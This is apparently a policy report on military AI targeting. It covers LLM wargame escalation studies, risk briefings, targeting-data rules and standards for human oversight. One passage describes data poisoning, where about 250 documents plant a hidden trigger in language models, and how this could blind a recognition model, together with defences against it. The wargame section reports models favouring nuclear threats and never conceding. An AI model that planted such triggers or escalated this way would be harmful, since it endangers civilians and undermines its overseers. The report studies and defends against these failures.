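The early experiments were fairly simple. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues gave five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, control of simulated nations that could make trade deals, launch cyberattacks, invade and use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all five escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were still more common, and nuclear strikes were rare. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and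 found that the models could be more aggressive.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the stated intention. Every game included nuclear threats or alerts. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, in one case. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

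In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time, but in games with one, it used them every time and won three-quarters. Payne also built in accidents that occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one. The opponent saw the action, but only the player whose move was changed knew it was an accident. Both times GPT-5.2 ended in all-out nuclear war, it had already chosen an extreme action, and an accident raised it to the highest level of escalation.

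*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a more controlled test than the long games. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and varied which state was deciding and how the text framed the danger. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM). Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

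For a briefing, the inconsistency matters more than the averages. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once and got a confident, well-written answer would not know that another run might have recommended something different. Answers also varied by state, with nuclear options in 31% of them when North Korea was deciding and about 10% when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different doctrines. They also cite Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

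Some of the evidence is less worrying. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games between copies of four models. War broke out in 65% of the basic games, but in only 42.5% of games when the players could communicate. It broke out in every game where the players were told there would be exactly ten rounds. A game theorist would expect similar behaviour from people, because a reputation for restraint is worth nothing after a known last round. One model, Sonnet, started no wars in the basic games. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models made similar choices to people in the first round but diverged later, and they justified their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation.

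All of these results come from games, and it is uncertain how far they carry over to a real staff. Payne's games had winners and losers, which may have made concessions look pointless, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Their multiple-choice format also left out sensible moves such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When they let models reject all the options in a sample of the escalation prompts, the models did so 19% of the time. The findings also apply only to the model versions tested, in their plain form, and a military product with its own instructions and documents could behave quite differently.

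The results therefore justify a rule that staff ask the model the same question several times, with and without a deadline, and show the minister the spread of answers, but they do not justify telling the minister that AI is warlike. If the model recommends a blockade in three runs and negotiations in two, the minister should hear both recommendations.

### Which dangers to brief first

Ministers have little time for briefings and negotiating governments have limited patience, so someone has to choose which dangers to raise first. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, defines an AI-powered military crisis as one that starts when a military AI system fails or when a government uses one in a dangerous way, and it offers several ways to set priorities. The usual method is to rank such crises by risk, meaning probability multiplied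 by seriousness. Another is to count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system could set off a crisis. A third is to rank systems by maturity, so that those closest to use get attention first.

Nuclear early-warning software, a general-purpose chatbot in intelligence offices and a drone swarm still in development would rank differently depending on the method used. By risk, early warning probably comes first because a mistake could kill millions, though this is partly a guess because nobody can estimate the probability. By number of scenarios, the chatbot probably comes first because analysts can ask it about anything. It also leads by maturity because it is already in use. The chatbot, an ordinary office tool that nearly caused a confrontation with China, therefore probably outranks the systems that usually worry diplomats on two of the three methods.

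Sisson concedes that there is no reason to trust one method more than another, but does not accept this as an excuse for doing nothing. In a reply published with the essay, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University agrees that the probabilities cannot be calculated, for lack of data on real failures. He prefers a mixed approach that puts mature systems first but also monitors immature ones, which can come into use suddenly. He also proposes a detailed log of errors, including cases where a system's decision differed sharply from what its operators expected. This log would supply the numbers that briefings now lack.

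Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, is less sure that the problem between the two countries is the lack of a method. Xiao (2025), replying under the same title, describes a security dilemma, the political scientist John Herz's 1950 term for the way one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Washington sees American export controls as a matter of national security, while Beijing sees them as containment. Xiao considers rebuilding basic trust the only viable way forward. She wants each side to mark out the sensitive areas where cooperation is impossible, stop enlarging them, and work together on safety principles and good practice elsewhere.

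Yet Xiao also calls a jointly built ranking of risks a constructive place to start, so she and Sisson disagree less than it first appears. If experts have to trust each other before they can rank anything, they will never begin. Ranking types of failure requires very little trust, because neither side has to admit that its own systems have failed. Even two different lists could be useful, since each government would then know which of its rival's systems the rival itself considered most likely to go wrong.

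### Exchanging a shortened version with a rival

Two rivals could not safely swap their full briefings, because each could exploit the weaknesses the other disclosed. If country A disclosed that its software misses rocket launchers under wet netting, country B would hide its launchers that way. Disclosing false alarms is also risky, though less obviously. If B learned that A's software mistakes food lorries for missile carriers, it could drive such lorries around to waste A's missiles, or park a few beside a hospital to provoke a strike that would cause a scandal.

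Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, suggests in another reply to Sisson that the two countries exchange their principles and documented processes for testing, "not code", and draw up a common list of failure types. He admits that the transparency needed to build confidence may expose weaknesses, or seem to. A shortened briefing along these lines could cover which steps of the targeting cycle use AI, what general kinds of error the testers look for, and how recently they tested. It could also state whether a person checks any AI-generated finding before forces act against a third state's ship or citizens. It would leave out error rates, the conditions that trigger errors, and everything about deception.

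Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, warn that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent. A government that has seen the list of failure types can at least consider a malfunction when a missile hits its warehouse. But A could bomb the warehouse deliberately and then use the list as an excuse, so B should treat the list as a reason to ask questions and never as proof of an accident.

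Beijing may not want even this for now. In the same collection, Sun advises the two countries to deepen the principles they already share on military matters and not to rush into substantive military dialogue or technical cooperation. He sees much more room to work together on civilian AI, including on hallucinations, and the two countries might start there. A chatbot that invents a ship's cargo has the same fault whether an insurer or an intelligence agency uses it, so experts could discuss the fault in civilian systems without either side revealing anything about its targeting.

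### Leaders who do not read or listen

An obvious objection is that busy leaders will ignore these warnings. Some will bypass their briefers. The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*, retelling a TIME report, relays an official's account that Donald Trump spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if he captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok predicted that many would welcome it, and American forces seized Maduro weeks later. The headline's claim that Trump was talked into a war goes further than the evidence. Daily Pakistan's *Did Trump really Ask Grok about ex-Venezuelan President Maduro before His Capture?* notes that no public evidence shows Grok's answer convinced him, and that the operation had reportedly been in preparation for much longer.

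According to the TIME report, Trump came away thinking that Grok was ingenious. One prediction that seemed to come true is almost no evidence of how often a system is wrong, but it is far more memorable than a table of test results. Yarhi-Milo mainly worries that AI could give leaders their own assumptions back with the authority of objective analysis. That worry applies here too, because a leader who likes the answer has little reason to ask for the error rate.

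The Minab case is harder to address because the commanders reportedly had the warnings and set them aside. They would probably have set aside a better-written warning too.

Governments can make the briefing a condition of use instead of advice. The armed forces would not be authorised to use a system in a given theatre until the minister or commander had signed its current briefing, and the signature would lapse when the model or the region changed. People read a document more carefully when they have to sign it, and an inquiry could later establish what they knew. The signed briefing would also help subordinates. A legal adviser who objects to a list of 1,000 targets is in a much stronger position with a signed page showing that only two in ten of the system's flags in towns were correct.

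Signing a risk briefing can become a formality. Some leaders may prefer not to be briefed, since their signature would be evidence that they knew the risks if a strike later hit a school. That reluctance is a reason to require the signature, but it also means that the rule will be hardest to get adopted by the leaders who most need it.

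## What rules should apply to targeting data?

Many of the weaknesses that a risk briefing would list begin in the data, often years before the briefing. *Benchmark II* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026), a conference report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), relays a Dutch finding that managing data takes roughly 80% of the effort of making an AI system work. Diplomats have given data a far smaller share of their attention.

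In *Bytes and Battles* (2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément of UNIDIR argued that debates on responsible military AI had concentrated on whether people can predict and explain what a system does, and had mostly neglected the data it learns from. Their paper splits the handling of data into steps, from collection to deletion. A framework could attach a rule to each step.

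### From collection to storage

Recognition models learn from pictures, and military pictures are scarce. Allies, services and contractors each hold some and may refuse to share them. Developers therefore use what they have, perhaps thousands of images from an earlier war in another country, which don't represent the place where the model will be used. Afina and Grand-Clément give the example of a model that learns to treat anyone carrying a gun as a combatant, which fails where civilians customarily carry guns. Computer-generated pictures can fill gaps, but they may omit features specific to the real place. Developers should have to state which regions, seasons and populations their data cover, and nobody should use the model outside those conditions without new tests.

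Armed forces also buy data or take them from the internet, and then often cannot tell who collected them or why. Such data can change after somebody has checked them. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses, and in 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that $60 would have bought enough expired addresses to replace 0.01% of the pictures in one of them. Armed forces can guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and rejecting files that no longer match. A fingerprint does not show that the original file was genuine, so commercial data of unknown origin should stay out of target files unless another source confirms them.

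Next, people label the pictures, and some labels are wrong because the category is defined wrongly. Lavender's training examples of militants reportedly included civil-defence workers. If the instructions told labellers to include such people, more careful labelling would not fix the mistake. A legal adviser should approve the definition of each category. Two people should label each item separately, and the developer should report how often they disagreed. The United States and the Netherlands both acknowledged in their 2023 defence data strategies that they still needed a policy on labelling, according to the CIGI paper.

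An enemy could corrupt what a targeting model learns by putting malicious data into its training set, which *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) calls data poisoning. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used about 250 documents to plant a hidden trigger in language models. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, but a similar one might make a recognition model ignore any launcher with a certain mark on its roof. A model with 13 billion parameters needed no more poisoned documents than one with 600 million, so a cap on the percentage of bad data would give little protection. It would help more to restrict who can add to a training set, log every addition, and have a separate team look for triggers before release.

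Once the model is in use, cameras and other sensors supply it with live data, which an enemy can fake. Afina and Mannsperger describe how a false detection could enter a warning system and spread through allied networks before anyone catches it. Staff should confirm a detection with a different kind of sensor before they share it as fact. The software should also alert them when its inputs look unlike anything in its training data.

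Rules should also cover what happens to data after a strike. Staff may overwrite the image that the model analysed, or a supplier may update the model, and then nobody can reconstruct why it marked a particular target. Armed forces should keep the input, output, model version and approval together, even after they retire the system, because an inquiry may start years later.

### When the place or the season changes

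An Air Force experiment shows how badly a model can fail on unfamiliar pictures. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior American intelligence officer, said in 2021 that a program had learned to find a single missile in pictures taken at a slant. On pictures of several missiles taken from almost straight above, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data.

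Maven has had similar trouble. Livingstone cites Pentagon data that put its object recognition at roughly 60%, and a Ukrainian developer's estimate that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps recognised a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's figure could fall below 30% in snow. The software has changed a lot since then, so these figures may be out of date.

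In a civilian study, *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a model to sort satellite images into 62 types of place, including military facilities and educational institutions. The model was right about 60% of the time on new images from the same years as its training data, which ended in 2013, with little difference between continents. On images from 2016 onwards, it was right 53% of the time overall but only 32% in Africa. A buyer who saw only the overall figure would miss the much larger drop in Africa.

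Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that if developers keep testing a model in one region and adjusting it to suit that region, it may get worse in landscapes where it once worked. Allies also share models, so one country may clear a system for the desert and another may use it in snow. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that nobody can assume it will work equally well there.

A basic check of a model's accuracy in a new area needs only a hundred labelled pictures from there. This will usually measure accuracy to within about ten percentage points, enough to tell 90% from 60%. A framework could require this test before first use in a region and again when the season changes. The main difficulty is labelling the pictures correctly when the army cannot send anyone to look.

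### Records that expire

Outdated records can cause errors even when a model recognises everything correctly, as Minab showed. The main American target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Its replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 to 20 years old.

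If 1% of fixed military sites changed to civilian use each year, about 10 of 1,000 unchecked records would be wrong after one year, 49 after five, 96 after ten and 182 after twenty. The 1% rate is invented, because no armed force publishes a real one. Whoever sets a maximum age for records is choosing how many of these errors to accept. Staffs may be unable to recheck a whole database every year, but they only need to recheck the records they are about to act on. At 15 minutes each, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts.

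The age of a target record should be counted from the latest evidence, not the latest review. Staff reviewed the building in Minab several times without updating the database, so its record would have passed a rule based on review dates. According to former officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers would also have looked at the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Unless they compared new pictures with old ones, they had little reason to doubt the record. The rule should therefore require that comparison and a check against public maps.

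Software can enforce an age limit on targeting data more reliably than a warning can, since commanders in the Iran war reportedly set warnings aside. American doctrine does not close this gap, because vetting a target's intelligence is optional, according to The Decoder. The target-development standards of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2016) offer a model for a stricter rule. An electronic target folder must contain certain entries, including one on collateral damage, before vetting, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. The date of the latest image could be another required entry. The same standards allow "expedited" vetting, so a framework would have to state that the age limit still applies in those cases.

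A school or other civilian site on a no-strike list should stay protected until somebody produces recent evidence that it has lost its protection, in line with the legal presumption that a building which normally serves civilians still does. Target records, by contrast, should lapse unless somebody renews them.

Even a correct entry on a no-strike list is useless if it does not reach the crew. In October 2015, an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the aircraft had taken off early without the list. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) instruction on no-strike lists, in force from that December, has separate procedures for verifying the list, distributing it and changing an entry's status. Planning software could also block the release of a target when the current list is missing.

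### Where each claim came from

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what people or programs have done to it since. Every claim in a target file should carry its source, its date, a level of confidence and a mark if AI produced it. A file on the warehouse might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Claim | Immediate source | Date | Confidence | Produced by AI? | Original source |
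|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse holds rockets | Partner agency's report | May 3 | Moderate | No | One informant, who heard it from a driver |
| The warehouse holds rockets | Daily intelligence summary | May 4 | High | Yes, a chatbot wrote it | The partner agency's report of May 3 |
| Three lorries visit at night | Drone video | May 2–5 | High | A model marked the lorries and an analyst checked | The video |
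| Nobody works nearby at night | Site record | March 2019 | None given | No | One daytime satellite image |

Both rows come from one informant repeating a driver's story, and the confidence rose from moderate to high when the chatbot rewrote it. Without the last column, two agencies appear to have confirmed the rockets separately. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting.

Counting the same report twice can greatly affect a decision. Suppose that before any report arrives, the probability that the warehouse holds rockets is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an informant is four times as likely to report rockets if they are there as if they are not. One report raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. A second, independent report would raise them to 16 to 9, or 64%. But the chatbot would have written its summary whether or not the informant was right, so the summary adds no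 evidence and the probability is still 31%. An officer who counts the summary as a second report will wrongly conclude that the warehouse probably holds rockets.

Intelligence agencies mistook repeated claims for independent evidence long before chatbots existed. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile biological-weapons laboratories. A chatbot can reword a claim that many times in minutes, and the different wording makes the copies much harder to spot.

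If one office marks its AI-written reports and another does not, readers may trust the second office's reports more. Afina and Mannsperger cite research reported by Google in which about one user in seven took unlabelled content to be unmodified. The field for this marking should therefore be compulsory in every report. Analysts could enter "unknown", but a report with the field left blank would be sent back. The report on the Chinese ship apparently carried no such mark.

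People will also skip the field if it slows them down. Tens of thousands of Dutch military personnel started using public chatbots before there was a policy on them, and the Netherlands responded by developing its own isolated system. An official tool like that could add the mark automatically, which is probably more reliable than asking analysts to remember it.

### Who looks after the data

Data pass through so many hands that it is often unclear who should fill in these fields. Afina and Grand-Clément list twelve questions for tracing any data set, including who collected it and why, how it has been processed, whether anyone has sold it, which laws apply, who owns it, and whether anyone has used it to train a model.

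The proposals in the CIGI paper would spread responsibility for targeting data. Governments and companies would follow common standards for disclosing how they had gathered and changed data. Contracts would set terms for exchanging data, so that a supplier could not lock a ministry out of its own records. Testers would try to break data sets in an isolated environment, as they already do with software. A named official, such as a chief AI data officer, would be in overall charge. Governments would also use a neutral forum, for example at the UN, to share what they had learned.

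Later work has mostly filled in the details. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend that, before deploying a system, armed forces decide how they will verify, update, store and eventually destroy data. *Benchmark II* describes an 11-stage data life cycle with technical, legal and ethical criteria at each stage. For the many states that will buy military AI instead of building it, Arguello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* offers five questions to ask before signing a contract. Buyers have the most leverage before they sign, because afterwards the supplier may be the only one who can say what data the model was trained on.

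There is some disagreement about who should be in charge of targeting data. The Dutch ministry makes each command responsible for its own data within a central framework, because it considers the people who use data best placed to look after them. This makes sense for noticing errors, but separate owners can easily end up with separate databases. According to The Decoder, at least two American intelligence databases have never been connected to the main target database. If commands own their data, a central rule must ensure that a correction in one database reaches all the others.

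The hardest question, which Afina and Grand-Clément leave to future research, is whether armed forces can keep up any of this in an operation where speed matters. They can do much of the work in peacetime, including labelling data, tracing commercial data and updating records of fixed sites. But they cannot check live feeds or new targets in advance, and will be able to follow the rules for those only if commanders accept fewer strikes per day.

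### Objections to mass collection

Some campaigners object to the collection itself. In its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026), Privacy International told states not to use "national security" as a blanket reason to escape regulation. It wants laws that specify which personal data armed forces may process, on what legal basis, and with what safeguards and oversight. It also wants a moratorium on AI for the use of force, including decision support, until international rules exist. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also calls for a moratorium until states ensure, among other things, that targeting systems do not use unreliable data or data gathered in breach of human rights.

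One worry is that armed forces merge data that people gave for unrelated reasons. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* objects to combining biometric, social-media and commercial data with military data, and argues that more data do not make a system more accurate. European data-protection law allows exceptions for defence, but Afina and Grand-Clément point out that a state has to show that each exception is necessary and proportionate. That requirement is hard to reconcile with collecting data in bulk to train a model.

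Militaries usually reply that more data can save civilians, because an air force that knows where people sleep can also avoid bombing them there. The Minab case gives this argument some support. A search of Iranian business listings turned up the school, and Albergotti suggests that an internet search could have prevented the strike.

Evidence that armed forces use data to protect civilians is harder to find. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, and reported that harm increased. This does not show that the software caused the increase, since the pace and type of strikes also matter. But states that defend mass data collection as a way to protect civilians should be able to point to a case where it did.

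A framework could allow broad collection of data about places and put strict limits on data about people. The public listings that might have saved the school described a building, while Lavender scored individual people. Under such a rule, armed forces could use phone locations to count civilians in a district, but not to nominate a person as a target. This would be hard to verify because the same phone records serve both purposes, and once an army holds them, outsiders have little way to know how it uses them.

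### What rivals could agree on

Rivals will not show each other their training images, sources or target lists. They could still accept common duties that reveal little about any of these:

| Subject | Joint rule | What each state would keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written intelligence | A compulsory mark on every claim, using common categories | The claims, the sources and the model |
| Age of records | A maximum age for the latest evidence on a fixed site | The evidence and how the state obtained it |
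| No-strike lists | No tampering with another state's list, and a prompt check after a credible warning of an error | The full list and all target lists |
| Logs | A minimum period for keeping them | Their contents, unless the state chooses to release some |

Marking AI-written intelligence should be the easiest rule to agree on because it reveals almost nothing to rivals. An age limit is harder, because a state that promised never to use an image more than three days old would reveal something about how often its satellites can photograph a site. A one-year limit would avoid this problem, since commercial satellites photograph most towns far more often than that, and it would still have flagged the record in Minab.

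States can share a practice without agreeing on the law behind it. NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) calls for particular care near places on the no-strike list. The United States entered a reservation to that paragraph, but its stated objection was that the duty to limit civilian harm comes from proportionality, not distinction.

Exchanging complete no-strike lists would be riskier, because a list of hospitals protects them only if the army that receives it wants to avoid hitting them. Humanitarian organisations gave the UN the coordinates of hospitals and other sites in north-western Syria so that the warring parties would spare them. In 2020, a UN inquiry found it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies had attacked several of the sites it examined. Rivals could start by sharing locations that are already public and agreeing on a way to report any that are missing from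 the other side's list.

States are unlikely to promise not to tamper with each other's training data. The law of war permits ruses such as decoys and camouflage, and armed forces will regard poisoned data as another ruse. States might still agree not to poison data in ways that make a model mistake schools or ambulances for military targets, since the victims would often be their own civilians.

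The main question about logs is how long to keep them. A few months would be far too short, since the Minab inquiry was still unpublished after nine months. Ten years would cover most inquiries and cost little, because the records for a single strike take up very little space compared with the surveillance video that armed forces already store.

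## What would count as adequate human oversight?

Careful records protect people only if someone reads them before a strike and can act on what they contain. Governments that use AI-enabled targeting generally promise that there will be such a person. Their wording differs, and an officer who approved a list of targets without opening any of the files could satisfy several of these promises.

### The standards on offer

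The oldest phrase is a human "in the loop". ARI takes its definition from Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, two American specialists on autonomous weapons. Under that definition, the system stops and waits for a person's approval. With a human "on the loop", it carries on unless a supervisor intervenes, and with a human "out of the loop", nobody can observe and correct it in time. ARI wants approval before an attack to be the legal default for lethal force. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. But the phrase only describes where approval comes in the process, so the officer reviewing the warehouse would satisfy it by pressing a button.

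The standard in American policy on autonomous weapons is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and in NATO's AI principles it is "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The word "appropriate" lets the standard vary with the weapon, which is sensible, since a weapon that intercepts missiles leaves its operators far less time to decide than one that strikes warehouses. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), addressed to the congressional defence committees, objects that the American phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite it at any time without a vote.

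Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 put forward in 2013. According to The Cove, 42 states supported it in a joint statement to the Geneva expert group in September 2025. ARI, drawing on a study of air-defence systems by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, lists three conditions for meaningful control: the operator understands how the system works, understands the situation around the target, and can scrutinise an output instead of deferring to it. The officer would therefore need to know that the model confuses food lorries with missile carriers, and that bakers work across the road at night. This standard is the most demanding, but its supporters have not agreed on how to test whether an officer meets it.

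Britain combines the two approaches. Its policy promises meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", so an officer could spend less time on a radar in the desert than on a building in a town. That works only if somebody has written down beforehand what each context requires. The article in The Cove suggests a three-dimensional grid for this, based on the phase of targeting, the time available and the role of the AI.

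| Standard | Who backs it | What the officer approving the warehouse would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | ARI, and the Pentagon in public statements | Approve the strike before it happens |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The United States, and NATO in similar words | Use as much judgment as the officer's own armed forces consider appropriate |
| Meaningful human control | 42 states and many campaign groups | Understand the system and the surroundings, and be able to reject the target |
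| Context-appropriate involvement | Britain | Carry out the checks set for a building in a town, if anyone has set them |

According to an article in The Cove, the American, British and NATO wordings are closely related because they all rest on the same duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Differences between the wordings can still cause trouble in a coalition. In the article's ninety-second scenario, the recommendation comes from a partner's model, and the Australian commander has to ask a legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" In practice, the article says, Australians working with partners follow whichever standard the partner has built into the tool. A country can therefore commit to a strict international standard and still use a partner's laxer one in operations.

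### How people behave when a machine advises them

Most of these standards assume that people who can reject a wrong recommendation will do so. Psychologists have found that people often accept wrong recommendations from automated systems, a tendency called automation bias.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, half of them with a computer aid. When the aid failed to report a problem that the gauges showed, students using it missed the problem about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, about 65% of the students using it followed the recommendation.

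A 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues is a closer parallel to targeting. Volunteers saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them without its mark and decide whether to fire a missile at it. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the 135 students in the first experiment reversed their identification about 58% of the time, and the 423 online participants in the second did so about 67% of the time. A common proposal is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's, but this result suggests that they may still change their view when the machine disagrees.

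In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an algorithm. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Brief training in AI could therefore make some officers worse at reviewing its recommendations.

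Accurate systems are also difficult to oversee because their errors are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images of simulated luggage for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. Similarly, a person reviewing targets that are almost always correct is badly placed to notice when one is a school.

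None of these participants was a trained targeting officer, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Officers might be more careful, or more tired and under more pressure to agree. ARI cites research on time-critical decision aids in which people checked less when they had less time. The operator of the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had under ten seconds to decide whether to fire. Armed forces could resolve much of this uncertainty by testing their own reviewers, but none appears to have published such a trial for AI-enabled targeting.

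Distrusting the machine can also be dangerous. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Oversight has to be judged by how often the person and the machine together get the answer right.

### How much a reviewer changes

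The surveillance system in the earlier example produced 5,850 flags, 900 of them military objects and 4,950 civilian. Suppose a reviewer examines every flag. An independent reviewer, who looks at separate evidence, passes 90% of the real targets and 10% of the false ones. A deferential reviewer passes 98% of the real targets and 80% of the false ones.

| | Real targets approved | Civilian objects approved | Share of approvals that are right |
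|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 4,950 | about 15% |
| Deferential reviewer | 882 | 3,960 | about 18% |
| Independent reviewer | 810 | 495 | about 62% |
| Two independent reviewers | 729 | about 50 | about 94% |

The deferential reviewer rejects about a thousand flags, which would look diligent in a report to parliament, but the remaining list is hardly more accurate than the original. How much a review improves the list's accuracy depends on how much more likely the reviewer is to approve a real target than a false one. The independent reviewer is nine times as likely, approving 90% of real targets and 10% of false ones, while the deferential reviewer is only about 1.2 times as likely, approving 98% and 80%.

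Even the independent reviewer leaves 495 civilian objects on a list of 1,305. A system that produces so many false flags still needs a better model or a narrower search, however carefully a person reviews its output.

The last row applies only if the second reviewer makes different mistakes from the first. The Cove's contributor proposes a "second pair of eyes" for riskier strikes, which is a good idea if the second person has other evidence, such as a recent ground report. If both look at the same blurred picture of a greenhouse, the second will usually repeat the first one's mistake, and is even more likely to do so after seeing the first one's signature.

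Independent reviewers reject more real targets, some of which may be launchers that fire the next morning. One independent reviewer rejects 90 real targets and two in succession reject 171, while the deferential reviewer rejects 18.

### Requirements that an inspector could test

A framework can turn "meaningful" or "appropriate" oversight into requirements that can be checked from records. Review time is the easiest to measure, since software can log how long a file was open. ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds before an autonomous weapon may attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. It reports that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after seven. But one of the two studies it cites tested how quickly drivers take in a traffic scene in front of them, whereas a targeting officer has to find out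 whether a record from 2013 is still true. ARI calls five seconds the lower bound of what is functionally possible. Even the Israeli officer who reported spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender took four times as long.

A better minimum review time would come from trials. Testers would mix known errors into a set of target files and measure how long reviewers needed to catch, say, nine in ten of them. If reviewers needed ten minutes for buildings in towns, that would be the minimum for that type of target.

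The same method works in operations. Airport security services insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert, and a targeting staff could insert false targets that the software would block from reaching a crew. Twenty false targets are enough to distinguish the two reviewers above, because the independent one would approve about two and the deferential one about sixteen. False targets also increase the number of errors that reviewers see, which should help with the problem that Wolfe and colleagues found.

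Each approval should rest on at least one piece of evidence that the model did not produce or process. An inspector could check this from the target file if the file cites the original source of each claim. Reviewers should also write a sentence explaining why they approved or refused. An identical sentence in 300 approvals would indicate that reviewers are copying it.

Reviewers need authority to refuse a target, and a refusal has to block the strike until new evidence arrives. Otherwise a commander could send the file to one reviewer after another until somebody agrees. Inspectors would look at what happened to refused targets and to the people who refused them. Several months without a refusal should prompt an inquiry. The system may be very good, or reviewers may be approving targets without checking them, and inspectors could find out which by planting errors to see whether reviewers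 catch them.

The review time implies a cap on approvals. If each review takes ten minutes, one person can properly approve at most six targets an hour. Approving 1,000 targets in a day would take about 21 reviewers working eight hours each, or twice that if a second person checked every target. A large air force could supply that many reviewers. The cap mainly stops a commander from increasing the number of targets without adding reviewers.

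Training is the hardest of these to verify from paperwork. Attendance records show only who attended, and Horowitz and Kahn's result suggests that superficial training may do harm. It would be better to require officers to pass a practical test on the system they will use, with errors typical of that system included, and to retake it when the model changes.

### Testing and reviewing software that changes

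Human reviewers work with the systems that testers have approved, so oversight depends partly on the quality of testing. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which compares several US Senate bills, finds wide agreement that the Pentagon should test military AI but little agreement on what the tests should demonstrate. Senator Adam Schiff's bill goes furthest on testing methods, calling for trials with a realistic civilian presence and an assessment of how operators and software work together.

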